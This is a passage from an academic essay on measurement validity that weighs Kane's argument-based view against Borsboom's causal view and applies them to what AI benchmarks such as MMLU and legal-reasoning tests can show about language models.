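Sometimes the two inferences are each sound but do not together support the conclusion. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials, and a separate study finds that reviewing lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in a product's drafts. Both results could be correct while a fifth of the reviewed memos are defective because the product failed to find a decisive case. The benchmark did not test searching, and the review study counted only made-up citations.

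In practice, companies have advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested such tools, those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers on more than 60%.

Inferences can also meet and still fail to combine. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a draft is defective, and Z whether the memo is still defective after review. The chance of a defective final memo at a given benchmark score is

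P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The sum runs over the possible states of the draft. A study of benchmark scores and drafts can supply the last term. A study of reviewers usually supplies P(Z | D), which leaves out the benchmark score. It can safely replace P(Z | D, B) only if reviewers do equally well on drafts in the same state, whatever the system's score.

Suppose, for example, that a high-scoring and a low-scoring system each draft 1,000 memos, of which 100 and 400 are defective. Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defective drafts, or 90%. If that rate applied to both systems, 10 defective memos from the high-scoring system and 40 from the other would get through review. But perhaps the high-scoring system mostly leaves out authorities, which is hard to notice, and reviewers catch only 60 of its 100 defective memos. The low-scoring system mostly invents citations, and they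 catch 390 of its 400. Then 40 defective memos from the high-scoring system and 10 from the other get through, so the firm would have chosen the wrong system.

A complete argument in Kane's sense would include the assumptions that join one inference to the next, so none of this refutes Kane, and Reynolds does not present it as a gap in Kane's theory. The problem is more pressing for AI because different organisations tend to produce different parts of the evidence. The developer has the benchmark data and the firm has the memos, and often nobody has checked whether their results fit together.

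### What counts as valid

The dispute between Kane and Borsboom is partly about what sort of thing can be valid. Kane applies the word to interpretations and uses of scores. He argues that only the people who use a test claim that it measures something, and that in ordinary English "valid" describes arguments and conclusions. Borsboom admits that "valid" is an awkward word for a test, but keeps it because he thinks it picks out an important property, which a test has when differences in the attribute produce differences in the scores.

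He argues that an interpretation of test scores can be valid when the test is not. His example is an invented "number test" whose only item tells people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and jokes that his studies support this, since the scores do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The interpretation is very well supported, but the test is useless as a measure of anything.

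A defender of Kane can accept all of this. The evidence supports the claim that the number test measures nothing, and it would count heavily against interpreting the scores as IQs. Kane never held that one well-supported interpretation makes a test good. The example shows that the two sides use "valid" for different things, but not which use is better.

Borsboom expects the objection that such odd interpretations don't count, and his answer is the stronger part of his case. If only some interpretations are eligible, he says, they must be those of the form "test X measures attribute Y". Such an interpretation is right if and only if the test measures the attribute, so validity is again a property of tests. But this step assumes that only measurement matters. "At most 3% of the reviewed memos will be defective" is also an interpretation of test results, and it doesn't mention an attribute.

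Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, finds both definitions odd. If validity is the strength of an argument, he asks, why not just call it strength? And if a test is valid when it measures the attribute, "valid" seems to add nothing to "measures". *Whose consensus is it anyway?* (2012) attributes many of the field's problems to "validity" having two meanings, only one of which is the factual claim that a test measures what it should. Some of the quarrel would disappear if each side used a different word, but they would still disagree about truth.

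### Well-supported interpretations that are false

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and they seemed to have ways of measuring it. Their evidence was good by the standards of the time, but phlogiston does not exist. In *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013), Borsboom and Keith Markus argue that Kane's theory, taken at face value, makes those chemists' interpretations valid, because it bases validity on how well the evidence supports the claim. They think this leaves out something important, but they also suggest ways Kane could meet the objection.

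The same situation can arise faster with benchmarks. Suppose a developer searches the training data for the benchmark questions, finds none, and concludes that the score reflects reasoning. Six months later, somebody finds paraphrases of most of the questions in the data. Borsboom would say that the interpretation was wrong all along. On Kane's account, the interpretation's validity was high and then fell, although neither the model nor the benchmark had changed.

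Defenders of Kane's approach can answer this. On Hathcoat's account, calling an interpretation valid means making a tentative judgement about the available evidence, which is not the same as calling the interpretation true. The chemists could learn the truth about phlogiston only through their evidence, and the developer was in the same position. Anyone who has to act needs to know how good the evidence is now. This is a good reason to make such judgements, but it doesn't show that validity consists in them. Most people who learned about the paraphrases would say they had been mistaken in thinking the interpretation was valid, as they would about a matter of fact.

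The argument-based view allows claims about real attributes and causes. Hathcoat notes that a follower of Kane can choose to defend the interpretation that "differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores", and would then agree with Borsboom about what needs to be shown. Kane resists demanding a causal theory of how attributes produce scores, because causal inference is difficult. That difficulty is a good reason not to demand one from a firm that only wants to predict defects, but a developer who says that reasoning produced the score should still supply one, because that is a causal claim.

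### Valid for a purpose

Larroulet Philippi reaches a view close to Kane's by examining the causal theory. He grants for argument's sake that the attribute exists, and asks what we could learn about a test from the causal condition. On the lenient reading, he thinks, we would learn too little even about which attribute the test measures. Intelligence may have a small effect on income, and income affects how much people travel for pleasure. Something that affects income usually also affects what income affects, so a survey of leisure travel would count as a valid test of intelligence. An exam would count as a valid test of air pollution and of the calories in the pupils' lunches, since these affect exam scores too.

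Borsboom could accept these results and say that the survey is a valid but terrible test. Larroulet Philippi replies that people want a concept of validity to certify instruments for the conclusions they need to draw. An instrument accurate to one decimal place may be good enough to test one hypothesis and useless for another. This point and his depression tests with opposite strengths lead him to make validity depend on the purpose of the research.

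Whether a depression test is good enough to rule out depression depends on how many cases it misses, whether or not anyone has counted them. Validity can therefore depend on a purpose without depending on evidence, so this view differs from Messick's. One can agree with Kane that a test is only ever valid for some use and with Borsboom that its validity is a matter of fact.

Higgins and colleagues defend the causal concept differently. They separate validity potential from realised validity, and hope this will encourage researchers to report evidence for each new sample. The distinction suits benchmarks well, because a benchmark may have the potential to measure reasoning in models that have never seen its questions, yet its score for a model that has memorised them has no realised validity. To find out whether an attribute affects the scores, Higgins and colleagues recommend starting from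 the interventionist theory of causation, which explains causes by what would happen if someone changed them.

Realised validity also accounts for some of Larroulet Philippi's cases. In the sleeping-pill example, the change in the depression scores does not come from the attribute, so the scores fail as measurements of improvement. The tests with opposite strengths are harder to account for, because the same scores from the same patients are good enough to rule out depression but not to confirm it. Neither the scores nor their causes differ between the two uses, so a purely causal concept cannot distinguish them.

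### Whether the existence question returns

The argument-based view lets people avoid asking whether an attribute exists if they keep their claims modest. Hathcoat's example is the Collegiate Learning Assessment, a test in which university students carry out realistic tasks. One can read the scores as showing how well students do on tasks of this kind, or how good they are at critical thinking. Someone who doubts that critical thinking is a real attribute can accept the first reading and reject the second. Similarly, the Ontario firm's conclusion about defective memos doesn't mention a capability, and Reynolds notes that one can check such a conclusion regardless of whether the capability claim is supported, unsupported or unnecessary.

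The developer who advertises legal reasoning has a harder choice. If "legal reasoning" only means answering questions like those in the benchmark, the claim is easy to defend but gives the firm no reason to expect good memos. To give the firm a reason, the developer has to mean a property of the model that produces correct answers and would also produce good memos. The developer is then assuming that this property exists and affects both kinds of performance, and by Kane's own standard must provide evidence for that.

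A high benchmark score fits both the hypothesis that a model reasons about law and the hypothesis that it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources, and adding more questions of the same kind would not separate the two. Reynolds illustrates the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" so that it covers emeralds examined before a certain date if they are green, and all others if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds examined later. To separate the hypotheses about the model, researchers could change the facts of a familiar case so that the usual pattern leads to the wrong answer. They would then be investigating what produces the model's answers, which is a causal question.

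The developer could instead be an instrumentalist and use "legal reasoning" only to sum up a pattern in the scores. A prediction of good memos is then only as strong as the evidence that the pattern extends to work like the firm's. Freiesleben thinks the argument-based view also cannot explain what such a summary means. A developer can use Kane's method to find that an argument depends on a capability existing, but the method doesn't explain what it would be for a capability to exist.

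## Whether something must exist before it can be measured

On the causal theory, a developer who says that a benchmark measures legal reasoning is committed to the claim that legal reasoning exists in language models. Borsboom argues that "test X measures attitudes" and "attitudes do not exist" cannot both be true, because he takes measuring, like photographing, to require that its object exist. People can look for the Loch Ness monster even if there is no monster, but they cannot photograph it unless it is there. Similarly, if attitudes did not exist, psychologists could still design a test to measure them, but the test could not succeed.

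An instrumentalist can make the two sentences compatible by using "measure" more loosely, to mean only that the scores behave as a theory of attitudes predicts. Scientific practice counts against this reading, because when chemists gave up phlogiston, they also gave up the claim to have measured it, even though the old readings were just as regular as before.

The existence condition allows researchers to build a test for an attribute before anyone has proved that the attribute exists. Instrument makers sold thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature was. A psychologist can likewise hypothesize that a test measures attitudes and then look for evidence. Borsboom calls such a hypothesis one of the more serious claims a scientist can make, and admits that it is hard to prove or refute.

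The attribute doesn't need a physical location. A rope's strength is real, but it isn't at any particular spot in the rope. Borsboom's claim is only about differences between people. He remarks that saying "intelligence exists" will start arguments at birthday parties, whereas hardly anyone will object to "differences in intelligence exist". This makes the condition look easier to meet than it is, because people who agree that pupils differ in how they handle hard problems may still disagree about whether those differences amount to one attribute.

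Researchers also do not need a complete theory of the attribute. Borsboom and colleagues base validity on what a word refers to, and people can refer to something they understand poorly. Merchants weighed gold before anyone knew it was an element. Psychologists can similarly suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence without having a settled account of how it relates to everything else.

### How psychologists came to believe in working memory

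Research on working memory shows how a claim that something exists can gain support. In the 1960s, influential theories included a single short-term store that held a few items, such as the digits of a phone number, for several seconds. Many psychologists assumed that people also used this store to reason and understand speech. If so, filling it with digits should have left people almost unable to reason.

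In 1974 the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had people hold strings of digits in mind while judging whether sentences correctly described the order of two letters. Longer strings slowed people down, but they still got most answers right. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington had also described a patient with brain damage who could reliably repeat back only one or two digits but whose long-term learning was normal, which suggested that the single store did less than the theories supposed. Baddeley and Hitch proposed that the store for digits is only one part of a working memory, which holds information and works on it.

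Other researchers then built tests that should distinguish the two. In a simple span test, people repeat back a list of words. In a complex span test, they also do another task between the words, such as reading a sentence or solving a sum. In 1999 Randall Engle and colleagues gave both kinds of test to 133 people, along with tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Two latent variables fitted the scores better than one, although they correlated at 0.68. Once the researchers removed what the two variables had in common, only the working-memory variable still predicted fluid intelligence.

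The boundary has since become less clear. In 2007, Nash Unsworth and Engle reviewed the evidence again and concluded that simple and complex span tests largely draw on the same basic processes, to different extents. The case for a mental workspace is therefore stronger than the case that complex span tests measure something separate from short-term memory. Support for both came from predictions that could have failed, tested using methods with different weaknesses. A single benchmark score, however high, is much weaker evidence that an AI system has a capability.

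### Measurements and indexes

Researchers create some variables by combining others, and the existence condition raises a special difficulty for these. In a reflective model, the attribute causes the item scores. In a formative model, the item scores make up the variable. As diagrams, the two have their arrows pointing in opposite directions:

- Reflective: intelligence → answer 1, answer 2, answer 3
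- Formative: income, education, neighbourhood → socioeconomic status

The one-factor model is reflective, because each score depends on ξ. A simple formative model is a weighted sum:

η = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃X₃

Here η (eta) is socioeconomic status, the Xs are income, education and neighbourhood, and the weights w set how much each one counts. A nurse who finishes a degree gains in socioeconomic status even if her salary and address stay the same, but her higher status did not cause the degree. The three components need not correlate. Dropping one of them produces a different variable, whereas dropping one item from a good intelligence test only makes the test less precise.

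Borsboom says that researchers construct socioeconomic status rather than measure it. He calls this indexing, and thinks the choice of components is a matter of convention and usefulness. Validity still matters for the individual components, since one can ask whether the question "What is your annual income?" measures annual income.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), who subtitled their original defence of formative models "A Minority Report", reply in *Notes on Measurement Theory for Causal-Formative Indicators* to a critic who had called for more theory to support such models. Their view is easiest to accept if the components cause some further variable and don't merely add up to it. Income, education and neighbourhood might together produce a person's social standing, which could show in how others treat that person. But then the standing must exist, and the weighted sum of the components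 would predict it from its causes. On the causal theory, this still wouldn't be measurement, because a measurement has to be an effect of the attribute.

The same distinction applies to benchmarks that report an average over several subjects. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge with 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A plain average over questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. They see no reason to assume that law is the better indicator of general intelligence.

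Suppose that these were the only two subjects, and that two models scored as follows:

| Model | Law | Chemistry | Average over questions | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 84% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 73% | 80% |

Model A has the higher average if every question counts equally, and model B does if every subject counts equally. If the average is an index, neither ranking is mistaken. A law firm has a reason to weight questions equally, and a school with pupils in both subjects has a reason to weight subjects equally. If the average is supposed to measure general ability, there is a fact about which model has more of it, and the two rankings cannot both be right. One such pair would not refute the existence of a general ability, because the residuals in a one-factor model leave room for knowledge of a particular subject. But if such reversals were common across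 many models, a general ability would explain little.

An index supports the claim that model A answered more of these questions than model B. It doesn't explain why, because A's law result is part of its average and so can't be caused by it. Without separate evidence that scores in the subjects are correlated, the index also gives no reason to expect a good result in medicine. If training on law questions raised a model's law score, the index would rise by definition, but someone claiming to measure general ability would have to show that the ability had risen too.

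Claims about what benchmarks measure have grown stronger. Sühr and colleagues note that the original MMLU paper said the benchmark measured knowledge that models acquire in training. The paper on a later version, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measuring general intelligence, which none of the original papers had claimed.

### The gavagai experiments

Researchers usually point to the correlations among a questionnaire's items to show that the items reflect a single attribute. In 2017 Andrew Maul, a measurement researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested how much these correlations prove by writing questionnaires intended to measure nothing. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias et al. (2020) describe his three studies and repeat part of the work.

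Maul started from eight statements by the psychologist Carol Dweck about whether people can change their intelligence. He replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine had made up for a thought experiment about translation. One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Maul gave the items to 400 people and calculated Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of a questionnaire's reliability. If the items have equal variances, it is

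α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha was 0.91, which most researchers would consider very good, and with eight items it corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. Nothing in the formula depends on why the items correlate. Two related factors accounted for 99% of the variance that the items shared. The gavagai scores even correlated 0.41 with scores on Dweck's original questionnaire, and very weakly (0.09) with agreeableness and openness.

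The rest of each sentence might have guided people's answers, so Maul removed it. In his second study the items were lines of mock-Latin placeholder text, and in the third they had no words, only a number. Alpha was 0.96 in both studies, and a single factor accounted for 92% and 98% of the shared variance, respectively. Maul concluded that researchers should treat good-looking statistics as the default for survey data, not as evidence that a questionnaire measures a psychological attribute.

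Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, accept most of Maul's advice but doubt that he had measured nothing. Each participant might have decided that "gavagai" meant some trait and then answered consistently. The scores would then reflect how changeable people thought their chosen trait was, and a latent variable could represent that. Maul's items were also nearly interchangeable, and in the third study they were identical, so people could be expected to answer them alike. Rhemtulla and her colleagues would have been far more worried if items picked at random from different questionnaires had done as well. In their experience, researchers usually have to work hard to find items that fit together.

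Arias et al. tested this explanation by giving the gavagai items to 610 people and then asking what, if anything, they had taken the word to mean. About 81% had given it a meaning.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | Share of people | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
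| Nothing | 18.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |

These results fit the explanation well. People answered the question about meaning after they had also seen the intelligence items, so some may have thought of "intelligence" only in retrospect. But that would not easily explain why alpha was so much lower among those who reported no meaning.

Maul's mock Latin is harder to explain in this way, because few people would bother to invent a meaning for every line. In a second study, Arias et al. asked 548 people how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A one-factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, and better than it fitted answers to real adjectives for extraversion. But a model that sorted people into three unordered classes fitted the invented adjectives better still. About half the people spread their answers irregularly over the scale, 41% mostly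 chose the lowest option, and 8% kept to the middle. A set of seven meaningful but unrelated statements produced no common factor, as Rhemtulla and her co-authors had predicted.

The invented adjectives may have measured people's style of answering, if they measured anything. The existence condition is therefore easy to satisfy if any attribute will do, because something always causes the scores. Rhemtulla and colleagues distinguish this weak claim from the stronger claim that a particular attribute is responsible. Only the stronger claim helps someone who wants to measure beliefs about intelligence, and good statistics for a set of similar items provide little evidence for or against it.

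In his rejoinder, Maul insisted that testers should state a causal theory of how an attribute produces the answers to a test. He thought Kane's reluctance to ask for one repeated a mistake of behaviourism, which had limited psychologists' theories to what they thought they could find out. Testers could check such a theory by fitting a model that matches it, or by interviewing people about how they reached their answers. They can therefore still use the statistics that Maul had criticised, provided that the theory comes first and could turn out to be wrong.

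Language models can produce the same illusion as Maul's participants. Personality questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and score some items in reverse. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, so it averages 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages on one standard questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model can therefore seem to have a human-like personality merely by repeating the same answer, and that chat-style models have shown this pattern.

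### Zhao's case for putting validity first

Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, agrees with Maul that psychologists often claim to measure attributes they have not properly defined. But he worries that if validation becomes an attempt to refute the existence of attributes, researchers will argue about what is real and forget what the questionnaire is for. The philosopher Kino Zhao, writing in *Philosophy of Science* in 2023, took this concern much further, arguing that theories of measurement should not make an attribute's existence a precondition for measuring it.

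Zhao argues that people call tests valid largely for practical reasons, and that this judgment is too weak to support a conclusion about what exists. Zhao is responding to the view that an attribute exists first and a valid test captures it, which can lead people to infer from a successful test that the attribute is real. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that children who were good at judging pitch also tended to be good at judging brightness and weight, and he concluded that intelligence was a real, innate characteristic. Defenders of the Big Five personality traits later made a similar inference when they asked how mere fictions could predict what happens in people's lives.

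The main evidence is that scientists and other test users often judge instruments without settling whether the attribute is real. A company might use a customer survey to decide whether a change in its service will increase loyalty and profit. If profit rises as the survey's makers promised, the survey has served its purpose. It is much harder to establish whether each customer has some definite amount of satisfaction, and Zhao doesn't see why the company should have to do so before calling the survey valid.

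Zhao also argues that measurement partly creates what it describes. To count a country's population, officials must decide what to do about tourists and people with two homes. Such choices can become entrenched because later surveys copy earlier ones. In the late nineteenth century, campaigners argued that wives' housework was a labour contribution that entitled them to a share of family property. Most people now agree that housework is a labour contribution, but Zhao denies that the older view was a mistake like miscounting the people in a room. German foresters went further and made their measurements accurate by planting forests whose trees were easy to count.

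Zhao instead proposes first asking whether a test does what its developers want in a particular setting. Researchers may then build a theory to explain why several useful tests work, and this theory may mention an attribute. Stronger claims require more evidence, so researchers should conclude that the attribute exists only if the theory proves powerful enough.

A realist can accept most of this and keep the existence condition. The condition concerns what makes a claim of measurement true, while Zhao is mainly concerned with when people are entitled to make one. Physicists can work out how sensitive a detector is to a proposed dark-matter particle while doubting that the particle exists. If it doesn't exist, they will not say that the detector measured it. The customer survey doesn't show otherwise, since it can predict profit without measuring satisfaction. Zhao even says that a useful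 test need not count as a measurement until someone has a theoretical reason to treat it as one.

The realist also replies that although officials decide by convention whether "population" includes tourists, they can't then decide how many people there are. The hours that wives spent cooking and washing were real before courts counted them as labour. In the German case, the count depended on the trees that were there, and the existence condition allows attributes that people have brought about. Developers who train models on tasks like those in a benchmark might similarly create the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

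Zhao's argument does succeed against inferring that an attribute exists because measuring it is useful. Housework is also a harder case for the realist than the population count, because facts about hours spent cooking did not settle what people ought to count as labour. "Reasoning" may be similar. If researchers disagree about whether a model that finds answers by searching through thousands of attempts is reasoning, they may need to decide which attribute they mean before they can ask whether it exists.

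### What could exist in a language model

Freiesleben thinks it is too demanding to require proof that a language model's capability exists before measuring it, but how demanding this is depends on what a capability is supposed to be. Sühr and colleagues imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. A reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. The reading is meaningless because a pulse comes from a heart, which the robot lacks. It is less obvious what a model would have to lack for its reasoning score to be equally meaningless.

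One answer is that a capability is a disposition to succeed under certain conditions. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed by "trying". On this account, a model that refuses to answer a chemistry question for safety reasons may still have the capability to answer it.

A disposition can exist without a common mechanism behind it. Torres Irribarra and Maul (2017), in *Causal Interpretations and the Interpretation of Causal Mechanisms in Measurement*, give the example of toxicity, which scientists often express as the dose that kills half of the animals tested. Poisons work in many different ways but share this effect. Torres Irribarra and Maul use the term "functional attribute" for an attribute defined by what it does. Such an attribute supports only a "black box" causal story,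 as when someone knows that a switch turns on a light but not how the circuit works.

If capabilities are dispositions, the existence condition is fairly easy to meet, but which capability is being claimed, and how informative the claim is, depend on the stated conditions. Suppose a model solves 85% of a set of problems when it can write out its steps and 40% when it must answer at once. It has both dispositions, and asking which is its real ability makes no sense until someone says what the ability is for. If the conditions cover only questions like those in the benchmark, the disposition exists almost by definition and is no evidence of how the model would perform on other work. A claim that the model would also succeed on unfamiliar problems in other formats is more informative, and it can be false.

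A capability could instead be an internal property, such as a set of learned operations that the network uses to draw conclusions in many subjects. Torres Irribarra and Maul would call this a mechanistic attribute. The existence condition is then very hard to meet. A model might score 85% using hundreds of real but unconnected shortcuts, without having any property that could be called reasoning. Another model might get the same score using general operations. If only the second model had the property, a benchmark could not compare how much of it each model had, but finding it would help explain why the second model succeeded on new tasks.

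Borsboom's view of intelligence suggests that a capability is a dimension on which models differ. Such a dimension exists only in a population. If all language models were equally good at reasoning, a benchmark would have no differences to measure, although each model might have the disposition to solve reasoning problems. The choice of population also matters, because small and large models together might differ mainly along one dimension, while the best models alone might have different strengths that no single ranking captures.

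A dimension that describes differences among people need not describe differences among language models. Sühr and colleagues say that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, but that researchers can check whether the measurement model behind a human questionnaire also explains language models' answers. For a one-factor model, researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts separately for people and for language models, then compare them. If these parameters differ, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have it at all. If they match, comparing people with language models is better justified, but the match alone would not show that the same attribute produced the answers.

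These meanings support different claims. "This model can solve problems of this kind" requires only a disposition, while "it solved them by reasoning" also depends on how the model works. "Model A reasons better than model B" requires a dimension on which the two can be ordered. The dimension fits Borsboom's definition most closely, because that definition refers to variation among test takers, but it must also be able to cause differences in their scores.

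## Whether differences between test takers can be causes

The "variation in the attribute" in Borsboom's definition of validity can mean differences between people or changes within one person. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the usual statistical models of testing can support a claim about why two people differ, such as "Einstein would outscore John on an IQ test because he is more intelligent", but not a claim about what went on in one person, such as "Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence".

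### Why a difference between people is not a cause within a person

In most studies that use the one-factor model, many people take a set of tests once, and each person's value of the latent variable ξ stays fixed throughout. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a cause has to vary along with its effect, as when someone strikes a match and a house then burns down. They conclude that a person's fixed value of ξ can't have caused that person's answers.

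The data also don't show what a probability means for one person. Suppose John is the person in the earlier example who has a 0.70 probability of getting "2 + 2" right. He might answer correctly on 70% of occasions, or 70% of the people at his level might always answer correctly while the other 30% never do. Either way, 70% of the people at that level get the item right. To tell which is true, a tester would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each answer.

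Borsboom and colleagues argue that we understand the objection "Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent" only by comparing Einstein with somebody else. The sentence "If Einstein had had the intelligence of a fruit fly, he would have failed the test" is based only on our knowledge that people do better than fruit flies, although it sounds like a statement about Einstein's mind.

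They also describe Einstein solving a test item, the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, holds the numbers in working memory, recalls how to add, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps, and it isn't a convenient shorthand for them either, because the steps differ between people. John and his equally intelligent nephew Peter may both fail an item, John because he forgets the pattern and Peter because he can't mentally rotate shapes.

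This part of the argument is less convincing. The power of a car's engine is not a step in the engine's cycle either, but a more powerful engine still makes the car faster. Intelligence could be a feature of the steps, such as how much working memory can hold. The authors do not rule this out; they hold only that data on differences between people cannot establish it, even if the one-factor model fits perfectly in a thousand studies.

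The causal claim is easier to defend when it is about differences between people. Differences in intelligence meet John Stuart Mill's conditions for a cause, because they occur together with differences in expected scores, come before them, and are necessary for them. But it doesn't follow that a person's intelligence causes that person's score. Similarly, genes may account for 90% of the variation in height in a population, but it makes no sense to say that 90% of one woman's height is genetic.

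### When the same dimension holds within each person

Inferring causes within a person from differences between people would be justified if a person could change along the same dimension on which people differ. Height is such a dimension. If Einstein can't reach the top shelf, he can put on platform shoes or have a taller man reach for it, and the effect is the same.

Many quantities don't behave like this. People who exercise a lot tend to have lower blood pressure than people who don't, but a person's blood pressure rises during exercise. Someone who inferred the short-term effect of exercise from the comparison between people would get its direction wrong.

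Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three possibilities for psychological constructs:

- **Locally homogeneous:** a person varies over time on the same dimension on which people differ from each other. Mood and arousal may be like this, and a causal claim could then hold at both levels.
- **Locally heterogeneous:** the structure differs from person to person. Distress might be a single dimension in one person and several in another, even if comparisons between people produce one neat dimension.
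- **Locally irrelevant:** the attribute hardly changes within a person, so it can account only for differences between people. Stable personality traits would belong here.

Researchers can investigate which of these holds by repeatedly testing the same people and fitting a separate model to each person's results. A single round of testing is not enough. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people who each had a different latent structure, some with one factor and others with two or more. When they compared the simulated people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors still fitted very well. Real data on the Big Five personality traits have also shown different structures within and between people.

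If an attribute is locally irrelevant, it is hard to say where it exists. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that it is a property of the population that depends on processes in individuals, though no individual has it. This keeps the existence condition, but it means that nobody could find the attribute by studying one test taker.

### Weinberger's objection and Borsboom's reply

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause only between people. His argument, as Borsboom presents it, uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which "do" means that someone sets a variable to a value instead of merely observing it. If ξ causes the scores on test i, then

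E(X_i | ξ = 1) = E(X_i | do(ξ = 1)) = a_i + λ_i

The earlier reasoning benchmark has an intercept of 71 and a loading of 8, so test takers observed at ξ = 1 score 79 on average. If someone moved a test taker to ξ = 1, that test taker's expected score should also be 79. Weinberger adds that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it, and ultimately in at least one individual. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores must therefore accept that changing at least one person's intelligence would change that person's score.

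In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom replies that there are two ways to change John's position on a latent variable, because the variable only locates people relative to each other. If intelligence has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "John is at 1" means that 84% of people are below him. Lowering his intelligence could move him to 0, but so could changing the population until its mean rises to his level. In the second case, his test score also falls if it is expressed relative to the population. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he could have finished second without riding any differently if somebody else had been faster.

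The reply relies on changing the population, which does not by itself separate causes from correlates. In the spelling and shoe size example, if John's school replaces his classmates with older children, his relative foot size and relative spelling score both fall, though neither affects the other. To avoid this result, the new classmates would have to match the old ones in age and in everything else that affects spelling. Nobody knows how to choose such people when the trait is intelligence. The school could instead raise the intelligence of the existing classmates, but that would be a change within individuals, which is what Weinberger says a cause requires. The cycling example has the same limitation, because a rider's place depends on everyone's times, and each time has causes in that rider's own race.

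A purely between-person cause therefore remains possible, but it explains little. Borsboom does not find this reading "desirable, plausible, or sensible", and he thinks it hardly makes sense, on this reading, to look for genes for intelligence or study what antidepressants do to depression. Weinberger's conclusion is also limited. An attribute that has an effect in at least one individual may not have the same effect in everyone, so it may not be locally homogeneous.

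Nothing in the exchange undermines the 2003 article's warning that a good fit across people does not show how any one person arrives at an answer. The exchange also shows a gap in the causal definition of validity, which does not specify whether the variation is between test takers or within them.

### Whether an ability can explain its own display

Even a claim about differences is empty if the attribute is only a tendency to get high scores. In a comedy by Molière, a medical candidate explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The psychologist B. F. Skinner objected to this kind of explanation in testing, in a remark that Borsboom (2009) used as the epigraph to *Latent variables*: anyone who turns the adjective "able" into the noun "ability" is in trouble. People do this when they see a language model solve problems, call this its reasoning ability,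 and then say that it solved them because of that ability.

The complaint is justified if "reasoning ability" means a tendency to answer this benchmark's questions correctly. The scores are then instances of the tendency, so the tendency can't be their cause. Borsboom and colleagues admit that researchers usually can't identify a latent variable apart from the scores it is supposed to explain, which threatens to make the explanation circular. They regard this as a problem for every causal account of measurement.

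A disposition explains more if it has a basis that we can describe in other terms. Tiny surface cracks make a glass fragile, and we can look for them before dropping it. If two glasses fall from the same table and only one breaks, a difference in their cracks can explain why. Fragility is then a name for having cracks, or something else with the same effect, and it is the cracks that cause the glass to break.

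The basis of a language model's ability would lie in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Success on other tasks is only evidence of such a basis. A model's tendency to solve puzzles need not cause its tendency to write correct proofs, or the reverse, since something in the model may produce both. If a different thing produces them in each model, each model's score has a cause, but "reasoning" does not name one attribute whose differences explain the ranking. A disposition can therefore satisfy the causal condition only when the models being compared share a basis that varies among them.

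### Variation between models, checkpoints and runs

Language models can differ from one another, and a single model changes during training, when developers save copies of it called checkpoints. A finished model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses its words partly at random.

| Source of variation | Example of a claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Between models | "Model A reasons better than model B" |
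| Between checkpoints of one model | "Further training improved this model's reasoning" |
| Between repeated runs of one model | "This model answers consistently" |

Most benchmark claims depend on differences between models, because benchmarks mainly serve to rank them. But developers often also claim that a new training method improved reasoning, which is a claim about changes in one model. Those changes can follow a different pattern from the differences between models. Suppose law and mathematics scores correlate at 0.80 across models because large models do better at both. A developer then trains one model further on legal texts, which raises its law score by 10 points and lowers its mathematics score by 3. A single dimension may describe the differences between models well even though this training did not move the model along it.

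Claims about one model are easier to test than claims about one person. A developer can copy a checkpoint, train only one of the copies and compare them, whereas nobody can make a less intelligent copy of Einstein. Sühr and colleagues also point out that a model can be tested repeatedly without remembering earlier tests. The repeated questioning that would settle what John's 0.70 means is therefore practical for a language model. Repeated runs would distinguish a model that scores 70% on a hundred questions by always getting the same 70 right from one that scores 70% by having a 0.70 chance on every question.

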